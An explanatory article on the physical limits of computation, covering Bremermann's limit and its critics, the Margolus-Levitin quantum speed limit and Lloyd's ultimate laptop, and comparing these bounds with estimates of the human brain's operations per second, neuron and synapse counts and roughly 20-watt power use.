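# Physical limits of computation and the computing power of the human brain

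## What counts as an operation, and what the brain is made of

Quantum mechanics and thermodynamics limit how fast any physical system can compute, including the human brain. Several researchers have tried to estimate the brain's computing rate, and comparing their estimates with the physical limits gives a rough idea of how much faster than a brain a physical system could in principle run.

The mathematician Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, conjectured that no system can process more than about 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of its mass. The computer scientist Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, concluded that the human brain performs between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second. Bremermann counted bits moving through the channels inside a machine, per kilogram, while Merkle counted events in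 nerve tissue, for a whole brain, so the units differ and dividing one figure by the other would be a mistake.

### Powers of ten

The number 10^50 is a one followed by fifty zeros, which is roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. Ten trillion is 10^13, and ten thousand trillion is 10^16. Raising the exponent by one multiplies the number by ten, a step called an order of magnitude, so 10^16 is a thousand times 10^13. Powers of ten are multiplied by adding their exponents and divided by subtracting them.

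An answer that might be ten times too high counts as good here, though it would be useless in most of science. Some of the inputs, such as how often the average nerve cell fires, are uncertain by a factor of ten or more. An error of that size only changes an exponent of 16 to 15 or 17, which matters little when it is compared with an exponent of 50. Merkle thought one of his own figures unlikely to be wrong by more than an order of magnitude and offered that as a point in its favour. In a newsgroup post, *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits*, Merkle (1989) quoted a reader named Thomas Donaldson, who suspected that a closer look might give him reason to doubt the estimate by a factor of ten but called that "trivia".

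### Bits, logical operations, FLOPs and erasures

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A coin lying on a table holds one bit, heads or tails. Any physical object with two distinguishable states can hold a bit, and Bremermann's examples were the presence or absence of a hole at a given spot on a paper tape and the magnetisation of a strip of magnetic tape. An object with n distinguishable states holds at most log2 n bits, so a six-sided die holds about 2.6. Bremermann defined processing more broadly than everyday usage does. He counted every bit that flows through any channel within the machine, such as the one between its memory and its arithmetic unit, so a bit sent twice is counted twice.

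A logical operation is one elementary step on bits. NOT turns a yes into a no and a no into a yes. AND takes two bits and gives a yes only if both are yes. For example, a microwave oven starts only if the door is shut and someone has pressed the button. Some of the later bounds from quantum theory are stated in logical operations instead of bits in transit.

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in floating-point form. That form is a computer's version of scientific notation, in which 0.00042 becomes 4.2 × 10^-4. Multiplying a price of 19.99 by 1.2 to add sales tax is one FLOP. Each FLOP takes many logical operations, because digital computers build arithmetic out of operations such as AND and NOT. FLOP/s means FLOPs per second. In 2020, a $10,000 graphics processor, the V100, could perform up to 10^14 FLOP/s, according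 to *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020), a summary of Carlsmith's work for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy.

Nerve cells do not store numbers in floating-point form, so FLOP/s figures for the brain need careful interpretation. Carlsmith compared the problem to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge, which has no clear answer. One can still ask how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge across the same river. Similarly, he estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to do the tasks that a brain does, given the right software. The minimum could be a good deal lower. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*, a study of ways to measure brain activity, gives a figure of at least 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain's synapses "according to one definition", but warns that the analogy with digital computers "should not be taken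 literally".

Erasing a bit means forcing it into one fixed state, whatever state it was in before. Wiping a blackboard erases information in the same way, because the clean board looks the same whatever was written on it. NOT doesn't erase information, since a second NOT restores the original. AND does if the machine keeps only the result, because a "no" could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. This difference matters because erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer put this minimum at kT ln 2 per bit, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020). Here k is Boltzmann's constant (a fixed number that links temperature to energy), T is the temperature above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.69.

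### Mass, energy and power

Each physical limit is stated per unit of mass, energy or power, and confusing these can make a comparison wrong by many orders of magnitude. Mass is the amount of matter, measured in kilograms. Energy, measured in joules, can be stored and used, and lifting a small apple by one metre takes about one joule. Power is the rate at which energy is used, and one watt is one joule per second. For a car, these correspond to its weight, the fuel in its tank, and the rate at which the engine burns that fuel.

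*The Natural Science Underlying Big History* gives the brain's energy consumption as about 400 kilocalories a day. At 4,184 joules per kilocalorie and 86,400 seconds per day, that is a little under 20 watts, about the power of a small light bulb.

Bremermann's limit is a maximum rate of computation per kilogram, and the Margolus-Levitin theorem, a later result from quantum theory, gives a maximum rate per joule. Landauer's minimum is the least energy needed to erase one bit, so it limits how many bits a given number of watts can erase per second. Bremermann used Einstein's equation E = mc² to treat the whole mass of a computer as energy available for computing. The mass of a human brain is equivalent to about 1.3 × 10^17 joules, and at 20 watts the brain would need some 200 million years to use that much energy. The limit per kilogram is therefore far higher than any rate a brain could reach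 on the energy it gets from food.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

Neurons are the brain cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. Carlsmith's full report for Open Philanthropy divides a typical neuron into three parts. The soma is the cell's main body. Dendrites branch off from it and mostly receive signals. The axon is a long, thin projection that carries signals away, and its far end splits into many branches.

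The inside of a resting neuron is about 60 millivolts below the outside, because pumps in the cell's membrane keep different concentrations of charged atoms on the two sides. Incoming signals raise or lower this voltage. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms rush in, and the voltage briefly jumps above zero. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon. Many axons have a fatty insulating coat called myelin, with a gap about every millimetre, and the spike leaps from one gap to the next. Merkle treated one such leap as a unit of computation and named it the Ranvier op (here, Ranvier operation), after the nodes of Ranvier, the anatomical name for these gaps.

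The branches of the axon end at synapses, the junctions with other neurons. A spike that arrives at a synapse can make it release chemicals called neurotransmitters, which cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the voltage of the receiving cell. The size of this effect differs from synapse to synapse and changes with experience, which is one way the brain learns. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025), an arriving spike triggers release only about 20% of the time.

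A synaptic operation is the arrival of one spike at one synapse, whether or not the synapse then releases any chemical. Carlsmith calls this a "spike through synapse". One spike in a neuron whose axon ends in 7,000 synapses therefore produces 7,000 synaptic operations.

The number of synaptic operations per second in a whole brain is the number of synapses multiplied by the firing rate, which is the average number of spikes a neuron sends per second. Sources differ widely on this rate. Carlsmith finds 0.1 to 1 most plausible, Quanta Magazine gives an average of 4, and Merkle used about 10. The choice of firing rate alone can therefore change an estimate by a factor of 100.

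### The brain in figures

An adult human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms on average, according to *Average rate of oxygen consumption of the brain*, an entry in BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological measurements. Individual brains vary, but not by enough to matter here. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) compares two sets of brains, one from four men, averaging 1,509 grams, and one from five elderly women, averaging 1,291 grams.

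The brain's power consumption is usually given as a round 20 watts. Balasubramanian (2021), in *Brain power*, compared this with the 80 watts used by the computer he was typing on. BioNumbers lists the brain's oxygen use as 49 millilitres a minute, and since the body gets about 20 joules from each millilitre, this works out at 16 or 17 watts. Other authors have used figures from 15 watts to Merkle's 25. All of these agree to well within a factor of two, which makes power one of the best-established numbers in the subject.

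The brain's energy use also barely depends on what the person is doing. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) reviewed brain-imaging studies of energy use in *The metabolic costs of cognition* and found that the brain uses only about 5% more energy during goal-directed thinking than at rest. The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight and accounts for 20% of its resting energy use.

The standard count of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study of the brains of only four men, aged 50 to 71. The researchers used the isotropic fractionator, a method of turning brain tissue into a suspension of loose cell nuclei, counting a sample and scaling up. Goriely calculated that a sample of four puts the male average only somewhere between 73 and 99 billion. The one other whole-brain study he could find used the same method on five women's brains and gave an average of 67 billion, with a range of 61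 to 73 billion for the true mean. The two ranges barely overlap, and Goriely found no clear explanation for the difference and concluded that the number of neurons in the human brain is unknown.

The difference between 61 billion and 99 billion neurons hardly matters for an estimate in powers of ten, since both round to 10^11. Earlier estimates varied much more, from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981, and in 1989 Merkle still allowed for anything between 10^10 and 10^12. The brain also contains about 84 billion cells that are not neurons, most of them glia, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Neuroscientists have traditionally seen glia as support cells, though some may also help process signals.

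Synapses are too small and numerous to count across a whole brain, so researchers count them in small blocks of tissue and extrapolate. The best counts cover only the neocortex, the folded outer layer. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) reports an average of 164 trillion in five young male brains, and *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) reports about 150 trillion. BioNumbers' *Average number of synaptic connections each neocortical neuron has* gives about 7,000 synapses for each of 20 billion neocortical neurons, or 140 trillion in total, but it draws on the same research, so it isn't an independent check.

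The whole brain must have at least as many, so 10^14 is a safe lower figure. The upper figure is less certain. Giving all 86 billion neurons 7,000 synapses each would yield 6 × 10^14, but AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* points out that the 7,000 figure describes the neocortex and that people have wrongly applied it to the whole brain. Carlsmith uses a range of 10^14 to 10^15 for the whole brain, which covers all these possibilities.

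### Headroom

Headroom is the ratio between the computing rate that a physical limit allows and the rate attributed to the human brain, with mass, energy or power held equal. A lift that can safely carry 800 kilograms and holds one 80-kilogram passenger has a headroom of ten. For the brain, the limit is calculated for 1.4 kilograms of matter if mass is held equal, or for 20 watts if power is held equal. The two results differ enormously because the brain, running at 20 watts, would take 200 million years to use the energy equivalent of its own mass. A headroom figure therefore means little unless it comes with the quantity held equal and the unit of computation used for each rate.

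A count of operations also doesn't measure ability. A machine can match the brain's rate in any of these units and still be unable to do what a brain does, because it lacks the right software, enough memory, or a fast enough way to move data. Donaldson, who had dismissed the factor of ten, thought this issue far more important, and asked Merkle what the significance of his estimate was.

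## Bremermann's limit on computation per unit mass

In a talk about evolution published in 1962, Bremermann conjectured that no data-processing system, artificial or living, can send more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second through its internal channels for each gram of its mass. This is equivalent to 2 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram.

The limit holds for a self-contained system, so the mass has to include the power supply. For a computer that runs on mains electricity, this means counting the fuel and the generator. Some people told Bremermann that the conjecture was too imprecise and that they would prefer sharper estimates for particular machines. He agreed that such estimates would be useful but thought his own was valuable because it holds for any design, whether the machine computes serially or in parallel.

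### The derivation

Bremermann used John von Neumann's word "markers" for the physical quantities that carry information in a machine, and considered markers that differ in energy.

Suppose a machine has eight units of energy for its markers and can distinguish two energies only if they differ by at least one unit. A single marker with all the energy available to it can be at any of nine levels, from zero to eight, so it holds log2 9, or about 3.2 bits. Two markers with up to four units each hold about 4.6 bits in total. Eight markers, each either empty or holding one unit, hold eight bits. The best design therefore uses as many two-state markers as possible, and the number of bits equals the total energy divided by the smallest energy difference the machine can detect.

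The total energy can't exceed mc², which for a one-kilogram machine is 9 × 10^16 joules.

Bremermann took the smallest detectable difference in energy from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which he wrote as ΔE Δt ≥ h, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. He interpreted ΔE as the uncertainty in a measured energy and Δt as the time the measurement takes. On this reading, a measurement lasting one second can separate two energies that are 6.6 × 10^-34 joules apart, while one lasting a millionth of a second can separate them only if they are a million times further apart.

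Dividing the total energy mc² by the smallest difference h/Δt gives (mc²/h) × Δt bits in a time Δt, or mc²/h bits per second. This rate doesn't depend on how often the machine reads its markers, because a machine that reads them a million times as often needs a million times as much energy in each one, and so can have only a millionth as many.

In grams and centimetres, c² is about 9 × 10^20 and h is about 6.6 × 10^-27, so c²/h is 1.36 × 10^47 bits per second per gram, or 1.36 × 10^50 per kilogram. Bremermann rounded c² up to 10^21 and the answer up to 2 × 10^47, which is still valid as an upper limit. For a brain of 1.4 kilograms, the unrounded constant gives 1.9 × 10^50 bits per second.

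This covers markers that sit in a memory, but Bremermann's definition of processing concerns bits in transit. He connected the two by pointing out that whoever receives a signal has to measure it, for example by reading a changing voltage or detecting particles of light. It seemed to him that any such measurement amounts to measuring energy, because the energy of a quantum (the smallest packet a signal can come in, such as one particle of light) is proportional to its frequency. A signal could also use polarisation, the direction in which a light wave vibrates. Bremermann treated that as equivalent to having extra channels, which he argued don't help because they all share the same total energy.

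Bremermann called the result a generous estimate. Part of any real machine's mass has to go into the apparatus that reads the markers. Also, ΔE is only an average error, so some readings will be wrong, and a machine that needs accurate answers must use part of its capacity to check them. Ordinary computers fall much further short of the limit. Lloyd points out in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that nearly all of a laptop's energy is locked up in the mass of its particles, leaving only a tiny fraction for computing, and that the laptop uses billions of electrons to store each bit.

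### Shannon's formula and the 1967 version

Bremermann checked his result against a formula that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had published in 1948. It gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry information without errors:

C = W log2(1 + S/N)

Here C is the capacity in bits per second, W is the bandwidth (the range of frequencies the channel can carry), and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. A telephone line with a bandwidth of 4,000 hertz and a signal a thousand times stronger than the noise can carry about 40,000 bits per second. If the signal and the noise are equally strong, the logarithm equals one and the line can carry 4,000 bits per second.

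A quantum of frequency ν has energy hν. If no quantum can have more energy than the whole machine, no frequency in the machine can exceed mc²/h. Bremermann used this maximum as the bandwidth. With a signal-to-noise ratio of one, Shannon's formula gives mc²/h bits per second, the same as before. This is weak support, because he had no separate reason for choosing a ratio of one, and a ratio of a thousand would have made the answer ten times larger. He had also left heat out of his calculation, so he had to interpret the noise as the random fluctuations that quantum mechanics predicts even without heat. He said he called the result a conjecture because he hadn't followed the problem into all its ramifications.

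Bremermann gave the argument about frequency a more central place when he returned to the subject in *Quantum noise and information* (1967). He described three barriers that any computer faces, set by the speed of light, quantum mechanics and thermodynamics. For the quantum barrier, he argued that one quantum of a signal can't have more energy than the mass of the whole system provides. Each bit per second therefore requires a minimum mass of about 7 × 10^-51 kilograms.

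By 1982 Bremermann had also tried to derive the noise from the uncertainty principle. Bekenstein and Schiffer (1990) report in *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information* that this version multiplies the original limit by log2(1 + 4π), about 3.8. They found the reasoning behind the extra factor obscure.

### Searches too large for any computer

Bremermann considered 2 × 10^47 a small number, even though it is far beyond any real machine. He was comparing it with the number of possibilities in problems that a computer might try to solve by checking every one. Chess has about 10^120 possible sequences of moves, a figure he took from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. A 100 by 100 grid of black or white squares, which is coarser than a 1960s television picture, can show about 10^3000 patterns.

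To show how limited any computer would be, Bremermann imagined one with the mass of the Earth, just under 6 × 10^27 grams. At his limit, it could process about 1.2 × 10^75 bits per second. He took the Earth's age to be at most 10^10 years, or about 3 × 10^17 seconds. In that time, the computer could process about 4 × 10^92 bits, which he rounded up to 10^93. With the unrounded constant and the modern age of 4.5 billion years, the total is closer to 10^92.

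Bremermann coined the term "transcomputational" for problems that require processing more than 10^93 bits. Such problems can look small. A circuit with 309 on-off inputs has just over 10^93 combinations of inputs, too many for anyone ever to test them all. Nor could anyone examine every black-and-white pattern on an 18-by-18 grid. The choice of the Earth's mass and age is arbitrary, but it matters little because each extra input doubles the number of combinations. A computer a thousand times heavier than the Earth could handle only about ten more inputs.

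For example, an attacker with no better way to break encryption has to try every possible key, and a 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, or about 1.2 × 10^77. With the unrounded constant, the Earth-mass computer processes about 8 × 10^74 bits per second. It would test every key in a little over two minutes if each test took one bit of processing, or in about 40 hours at a more realistic thousand bits per key.

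These times are short mainly because the computer is so large, rather than because the key is weak. A one-kilogram computer at the same limit, also testing one key per bit, would need about 3 × 10^19 years, roughly two billion times the age of the universe. With a 512-bit key, even the Earth-mass computer would need about 5 × 10^71 years. Cryptographers can use this kind of calculation to choose a key too long for any amount of hardware to find by trial and error, though such a key does not protect against an attacker who finds a shortcut.

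Bremermann drew a similar conclusion about computing in general. He thought faster machines would greatly help with ordinary tasks, but that problems with vast numbers of possibilities could be solved only with better methods. For such problems, he wrote in 1962, "present day computers are about as fast as they ever will be". He was talking about what is possible in principle, and the claim holds in that sense because a computer 10^40 times faster could add only about 133 yes-or-no choices to an exhaustive search. Chess programs later overtook the best human players while examining only a minute fraction of the 10^120 sequences.

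Bremermann saw evolution as a search of this kind. Even if each of 10,000 genes came in only two forms, there would be about 10^3000 combinations, so life can't have reached its present state by trying them all. Changing one gene at a time is much quicker, but it can get stuck where no single change helps and only two or more together would. He suspected that sexual reproduction helps species past such points by combining genes from different parents. He and a programmer, S. Salaff, tried the idea on a computer by combining partial solutions to mathematical problems. On one type of problem, this came close to the answer within seconds with up to four variables but stalled at eight.

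### The time a signal takes to cross the machine

Bremermann's limit applies to all the channels in a machine combined and doesn't set a separate limit on the speed of each one. The mathematician W. W. Bledsoe, who heard about the conjecture in 1960, derived a limit on memory access time, the time a computer takes to read something from its memory and send it where it is needed. With a shorter access time, signals can't travel as far, so the machine has to be smaller. It then has less mass, and by Bremermann's limit it can read fewer bits in the time available. Assuming that the material is no more than 20 times as dense as water, Bledsoe calculated that the machine could no longer read even two bits when the access time fell below 10^-20 seconds, in which light travels about a thirtieth of the width of an atom.

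A computer that takes one step at a time can therefore perform at most about 10^20 steps per second, about twenty billion times the clock rate of a modern processor. Bremermann noted that this limit doesn't restrict a large machine that handles many pieces of data at once.

Gorelik (2009), in *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics*, dropped the assumption about density and brought in gravity. He argued that Bremermann had ignored the size of the processor, and so had in effect allowed signals to cross it instantly. Adding mass shortens the minimum time that Bremermann's formula allows for one operation. But a heavier processor must also be larger to avoid collapsing into a black hole, so signals take longer to cross it. The best tradeoff between mass and size gives about 10^-43 seconds per operation, which limits a processor that performs one operation at a time to 10^43 bits per second, whatever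 its mass.

Gorelik concluded that this figure should replace Bremermann's. That is correct for a processor that performs its steps one at a time, but a machine with many parts working in parallel can exceed 10^43 in total, and the brain is such a machine.

### Objections to the argument

Critics found more serious faults in Bremermann's reasoning. Lloyd lists three: Bremermann misread the uncertainty relation, overlooked energy levels that several states share, and ignored non-linear forms of communication.

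Lloyd explains that the uncertainty relation between energy and time limits how fast a system can change. If the energy of a quantum state is spread over a range ΔE, the state needs a time of at least h/4ΔE to become one that a measurement can reliably distinguish from it. The relation was commonly misread to mean that a precise measurement of energy must take a long time, which the physicists Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm showed to be false in the early 1960s. Landauer recalled in 1991 that using the uncertainty principle to calculate a minimum energy for computing had seemed obvious to many people.

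This removes a step that Bremermann's derivation needs, since he used the supposed slowness of measurement to decide how finely a machine could divide its energy. The size of his answer changes little. The corrected relation also consists of Planck's constant divided by an energy, and the Margolus-Levitin theorem, a later result built on it, gives a figure only four times mc²/h, though it counts logical operations instead of bits in transit.

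The objection about shared energy levels is that Bremermann treated different states as if they always had different energies. Physicists call an energy level degenerate if two or more distinct states have exactly that energy. For example, a sender might be able to send a single photon down any of a thousand identical optical fibres. The energy is the same whichever fibre the sender chooses, but the choice conveys about ten bits. Bremermann considered using several channels and concluded that their number made no difference because they shared the energy. That is wrong in this example, though the error grows slowly, since a choice among a million fibres would convey only about twenty bits.

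Shannon's formula describes a linear channel, in which noise adds to the signal, as on an ordinary telephone line. Landauer was the main critic of assuming that channels are linear. In *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding* (1994), he complained that researchers had treated the formula as a law for all communication, which Shannon had never claimed. People also communicate by mailing letters and floppy disks, and Landauer had described ways to send a bit with as little energy loss as one likes, if it is sent slowly.

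This is a good reason to distrust Bremermann's check against Shannon's formula. It is a weaker reason to doubt the limit itself, because Landauer was concerned with the energy that a message turns into heat, whereas Bremermann counted all the energy in the machine, whether or not the machine uses it up. A floppy disk may lose very little energy in the post, but its whole mass counts towards Bremermann's total.

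### How far the limit was vindicated

Bekenstein and Schiffer accepted much of the criticism but concluded that Bremermann's work had been "vindicated to some extent", because other arguments lead to a limit of the same form. Their most rigorous argument uses neither Shannon's formula nor any assumption about how long a measurement takes.

They treated a signal of duration τ as one cycle of a repeating wave. The energy of each quantum is then a whole multiple of h/τ, which can serve as the unit of energy. A message is a choice of quanta within the sender's fixed energy budget.

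With a budget of three units, the sender can choose from seven messages: no quanta, one quantum of one, two or three units, two quanta of one unit each, one quantum of one unit together with one of two, or three quanta of one unit each. Counting the messages exactly becomes difficult for large budgets, so Bekenstein and Schiffer used a simpler method that overcounts them by treating "one unit, then two" and "two units, then one" as different messages. This gives eight messages, or 2^3, for three units, and an upper limit of 2^n messages, or n bits, for n units. An energy E contains Eτ/h units, so the signal carries at most Eτ/h bits in a time τ, or E/h bits per second. If E is the energy equivalent of a mass m, this limit equals Bremermann's mc²/h.

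The proof also shows that the energy spent per bit, multiplied by the time in which the message arrives, is at least h. This is a sound replacement for the relation that Bremermann misread.

The limit relies on some simplifications. A real signal starts and stops, so its quanta do not have exact energies, and Bekenstein and Schiffer judged that the true limit is probably a little higher as a result. The limit also assumes that the energy budget is a firm maximum. If only the average energy is fixed, and the receiver knows when to expect a message, then receiving nothing also conveys information, and very faint signals can exceed the limit.

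Bremermann's limit holds for long messages on a single channel, but it is far above the rate they can reach. Steady transmission has a stricter limit, under which doubling the rate requires four times the power. Bremermann's formula gives the better estimate only for short bursts of up to about ten bits.

They also found that in an orderly system with many channels, such as a bundle of separate optical fibres, the limit rises with the logarithm of the number of channels, much as in the example of the single particle of light. A million channels raise it about twentyfold. Even if each of 10^15 synapses in a brain counted as a channel, the limit would rise only about fiftyfold, which adds less than 2 to an exponent of 50.

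In a less orderly system, the receiver may be unable to recognise a signal until some minimum fraction of the channels is active. Bekenstein and Schiffer gave the example of the optic nerve, which has many fibres, only a few of which need to fire for a dim object to be visible. In such a system the limit does not depend on the number of channels, and ranges from about 0.6 times E/h if half of them must be active to about 5 times E/h if one in a thousand must be. They wrote that Bremermann had to that extent been right to apply his limit to systems with many channels.

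Information can also be sent by moving an object that stores it, as with Landauer's floppy disks. Bekenstein had earlier derived the maximum information that an object of given size and energy can hold. Since the object can't travel faster than light, it can't deliver that information at a rate above about 57 times E/h. All these corrections leave an uncertainty of one or two orders of magnitude in a limit of about 10^50.

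The result has since entered general use. *Non-uniform magnetic field as a booster for quantum speed limit*, a 2021 physics paper, calls it the Bremermann-Bekenstein bound. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, uses Bremermann's name for a limit on how many times a computer can flip a bit in a given period. But Bremermann counted transmitted bits, and Bekenstein and Schiffer proved their version only for signals. Bekenstein and Schiffer left out computation because they thought its relation to communication was not yet well enough understood. A limit on bit flips has to come from the corrected uncertainty relation, applied to the changes of state inside the computer.

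## Later bounds from quantum theory and gravity

A computer performs a logical operation only when something in it physically changes, such as the charge on a wire or the direction of an atom's spin. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for such changes, called the quantum speed limit.

### How fast a quantum system can change

Werner Heisenberg proposed his uncertainty relation between energy and time in 1927, on grounds of plausibility. Physicists took a long time to agree on its meaning, as Deffner and Campbell (2017) recount in *Quantum speed limits*. Einstein challenged it with a thought experiment in which a clock-driven shutter opens briefly at a known moment and lets some light escape from a box. Weighing the box before and after gives the energy of that light through E = mc², so an experimenter could apparently know both the time and the energy exactly. Niels Bohr replied that reading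 the clock and weighing the box involve the uncertainty relation between position and momentum. Deffner and Campbell find this reply insightful but unsatisfactory, because it doesn't explain why a relation between energy and time should exist at all.

In 1945, Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm interpreted the time in the energy-time uncertainty relation as the time a system needs to change. Bremermann's derivation lacked this corrected interpretation.

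Two quantum states are fully distinguishable if a single measurement can always tell them apart. An electron's spin-up and spin-down states are fully distinguishable. A sideways spin is not fully distinguishable from either, because measuring whether the spin is up or down will sometimes give the same result for a sideways spin as for an up or down one. A reliable bit needs two fully distinguishable states, so flipping it takes at least as long as the system needs to get from one to the other.

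A system with one exact energy never changes measurably. A system can change only if it is in a superposition, a quantum combination of states with different energies. Mandelstam and Tamm derived the minimum time of h/4ΔE quoted earlier, where ΔE is the spread of those energies. *100±Δt Years of Quantum Uncertainty* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes such speed limits from uncertainty relations proper, which concern pairs of quantities that no one can measure together.

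This formula doesn't limit a computer's speed by its available energy, because a system can have a low average energy and a very large spread. For example, if a measurement would find a million units of energy one time in a million and zero otherwise, the average is one unit but the spread is about a thousand. The formula therefore doesn't rule out a machine that runs arbitrarily fast on very little energy.

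### The Margolus-Levitin theorem

In 1998, Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that a system with average energy E takes at least a time h/4E to reach a distinguishable state, however large its energy spread. They measured E from the energy of the ground state, the lowest the system can have.

Lloyd illustrated the theorem with the flip of one quantum bit, or qubit. Each energy ε in a superposition has a phase that turns like the hand of a clock, at ε/h turns per second. Lloyd's qubit is an equal superposition of two energies, which can be set at zero and 2E, so its average energy is E. The hand for zero energy stands still, and the other makes 2E/h turns per second. The qubit is in state 0 when the hands point the same way and in state 1 when they point in opposite directions. Half a turn therefore flips it from 0 to 1 in h/4E, exactly the minimum time,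 and another half turn brings it back to 0.

The proof covers superpositions of any number of energies. Let p_n be the probability of finding energy E_n. Margolus and Levitin added up all the clock hands as arrows, each with length p_n, and called the sum S. The system has reached a distinguishable state when the arrows cancel and S is zero. For any x of zero or more,

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

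Setting x to 2πE_n t/h for each energy, multiplying by p_n and adding up gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

where Re S and Im S are the horizontal and vertical parts of the summed arrow. If S is zero, both parts are zero, so 4Et/h must be at least 1 and t must be at least h/4E.

One joule therefore allows up to 6 × 10^33 flips per second. Margolus and Levitin give a limit of about 3 × 10^33 operations per second per joule, because a long computation must keep reaching new states instead of alternating between two. They proved that a system cycling at a steady rate through N distinguishable states needs at least (N−1)/N × h/2E for each step. This equals h/4E for two states and approaches h/2E as N grows.

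Published versions of the theorem differ by a factor of two because they describe different cases. Lloyd gives h/4E, which matches the original for a single change, while Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, gives h/2E, the figure for long sequences. *Spacetime foam* (2008), which repeats the proof in an appendix, also gives h/4E. The factor of two does not affect comparisons in powers of ten.

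Sönnerborn (2025), in *Systems that saturate the Margolus–Levitin quantum speed limit*, showed that only systems restricted to two energy levels, the lowest and one above it, can reach the limit exactly. He extended this result to noisy systems and found that noise can make the limit unreachable. He also points out that the theorem does not hold in general for systems driven by changing outside forces. Most real gates are driven this way, so applying the theorem safely requires counting the control equipment as part of the computer, much as Bremermann counted the power supply.

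Individual qubits do come close to the speed limit. Lloyd noted that quantum computers based on nuclear magnetic resonance, which store bits in the spins of atomic nuclei, already flipped them at the maximum speed for the energy of the interaction between nucleus and magnetic field. *Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit* (2025) does the reverse calculation for a superconducting IBM processor, using the measured duration of its gates to work out the least energy they could be using. The results were similar to the energies such circuits normally run on, which suggests that the gates operate near the speed limit. They are still slow by the standards of this section because the energies are tiny. For three-qubit gates, the minimum was about 10^-28 joules, which allows about one flip every two microseconds.

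### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd applied the theorem to a whole computer in 2000. A gate with energy Eᵢ can perform at most 4Eᵢ/h operations per second. Adding the limits for all the gates gives a maximum of 4E/h for a computer with total energy E.

Lloyd imagined an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre that computes using its entire mass as energy. That energy, mc², is 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. This is four times Bremermann's limit of mc²/h, because the minimum time per operation is h/4E, whereas Bremermann in effect used h/E. Lloyd halves the rate for operations that cycle through many states.

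The theorem describes isolated systems, which never erase information, but an operation such as AND does. Lloyd therefore used the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third input starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and no information is lost because the first two inputs pass through unchanged. Toffoli gates can perform any logical operation in this way, at the same maximum speed as a simple flip.

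Running many gates in parallel does not increase the total number of operations a computer can perform per second with a given amount of energy. A single gate with all the energy E can perform 4E/h operations per second. If a thousand gates share that energy equally, each runs a thousandth as fast. Many slow gates suit problems that divide into independent parts, while a few fast gates are better when each step needs the result of the last.

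Entropy limits the laptop's memory because it measures how many states a system with a given energy and volume could be in, and therefore how many bits it can store. Lloyd estimated the largest possible entropy by treating the laptop's one kilogram of mass as pure radiation filling its one-litre volume. The radiation would have a temperature of 5.9 × 10^8 kelvin and could store about 2 × 10^31 bits. Uncertainty about particle physics has little effect on this figure, since ten thousand times as many kinds of low-mass particle would raise it only tenfold.

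Dividing the operations among the bits lets each bit flip about 10^19 times per second. Each bit can therefore flip about ten billion times in the third of a nanosecond that light takes to cross ten centimetres. Distant parts of the laptop would have to work almost independently, making it highly parallel.

Bekenstein's limit, mentioned above, restricts how much information an object can hold. In Deffner and Campbell's notation, an object with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is h/2π. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this gives 1.6 × 10^42 bits, nearly a hundred billion times Lloyd's estimate. Lloyd's figure is a more useful guide to the memory of such a computer because he got it by counting the states of a particular kind of contents. According to Lloyd, black holes are the objects that reach Bekenstein's limit.

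Deffner (2020), in *Quantum speed limits and the maximal rate of information production*, sought a more rigorous basis for Bremermann's and Bekenstein's limits. He considered Bremermann's use of Shannon's noise energy unsound, and wanted a proof that, unlike Bekenstein's, did not depend on black holes. He combined the Fannes inequality, which limits how much the entropy of two quantum states can differ if the states are close together, with the quantum speed limit, which restricts how far a state can move in a given time. The resulting bound on how fast the information in a system can change is roughly the number of bits the system can hold multiplied by the average speed at which its state changes. In simple cases that speed is the energy divided by ħ, so the bound has the same form as the older limits. But the extra factor for memory makes it far looser than Bremermann's number for any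 large computer, so it supports the form of his limit more than its value.

### Errors, heat and ordinary matter

Lloyd's total depends on using all of mc², which ordinary matter can't do. In the theorem, E includes only energy above the ground state, and Margolus and Levitin add that if a system cannot go below some minimum energy, E should be measured from there. Very little of the mc² in a cold block of iron counts, because nearly all of it belongs to nuclei that will not disappear. To use the whole amount, the laptop would have to turn its matter into radiation, with memory contents that Lloyd compared to a thermonuclear explosion, and still control that radiation precisely.

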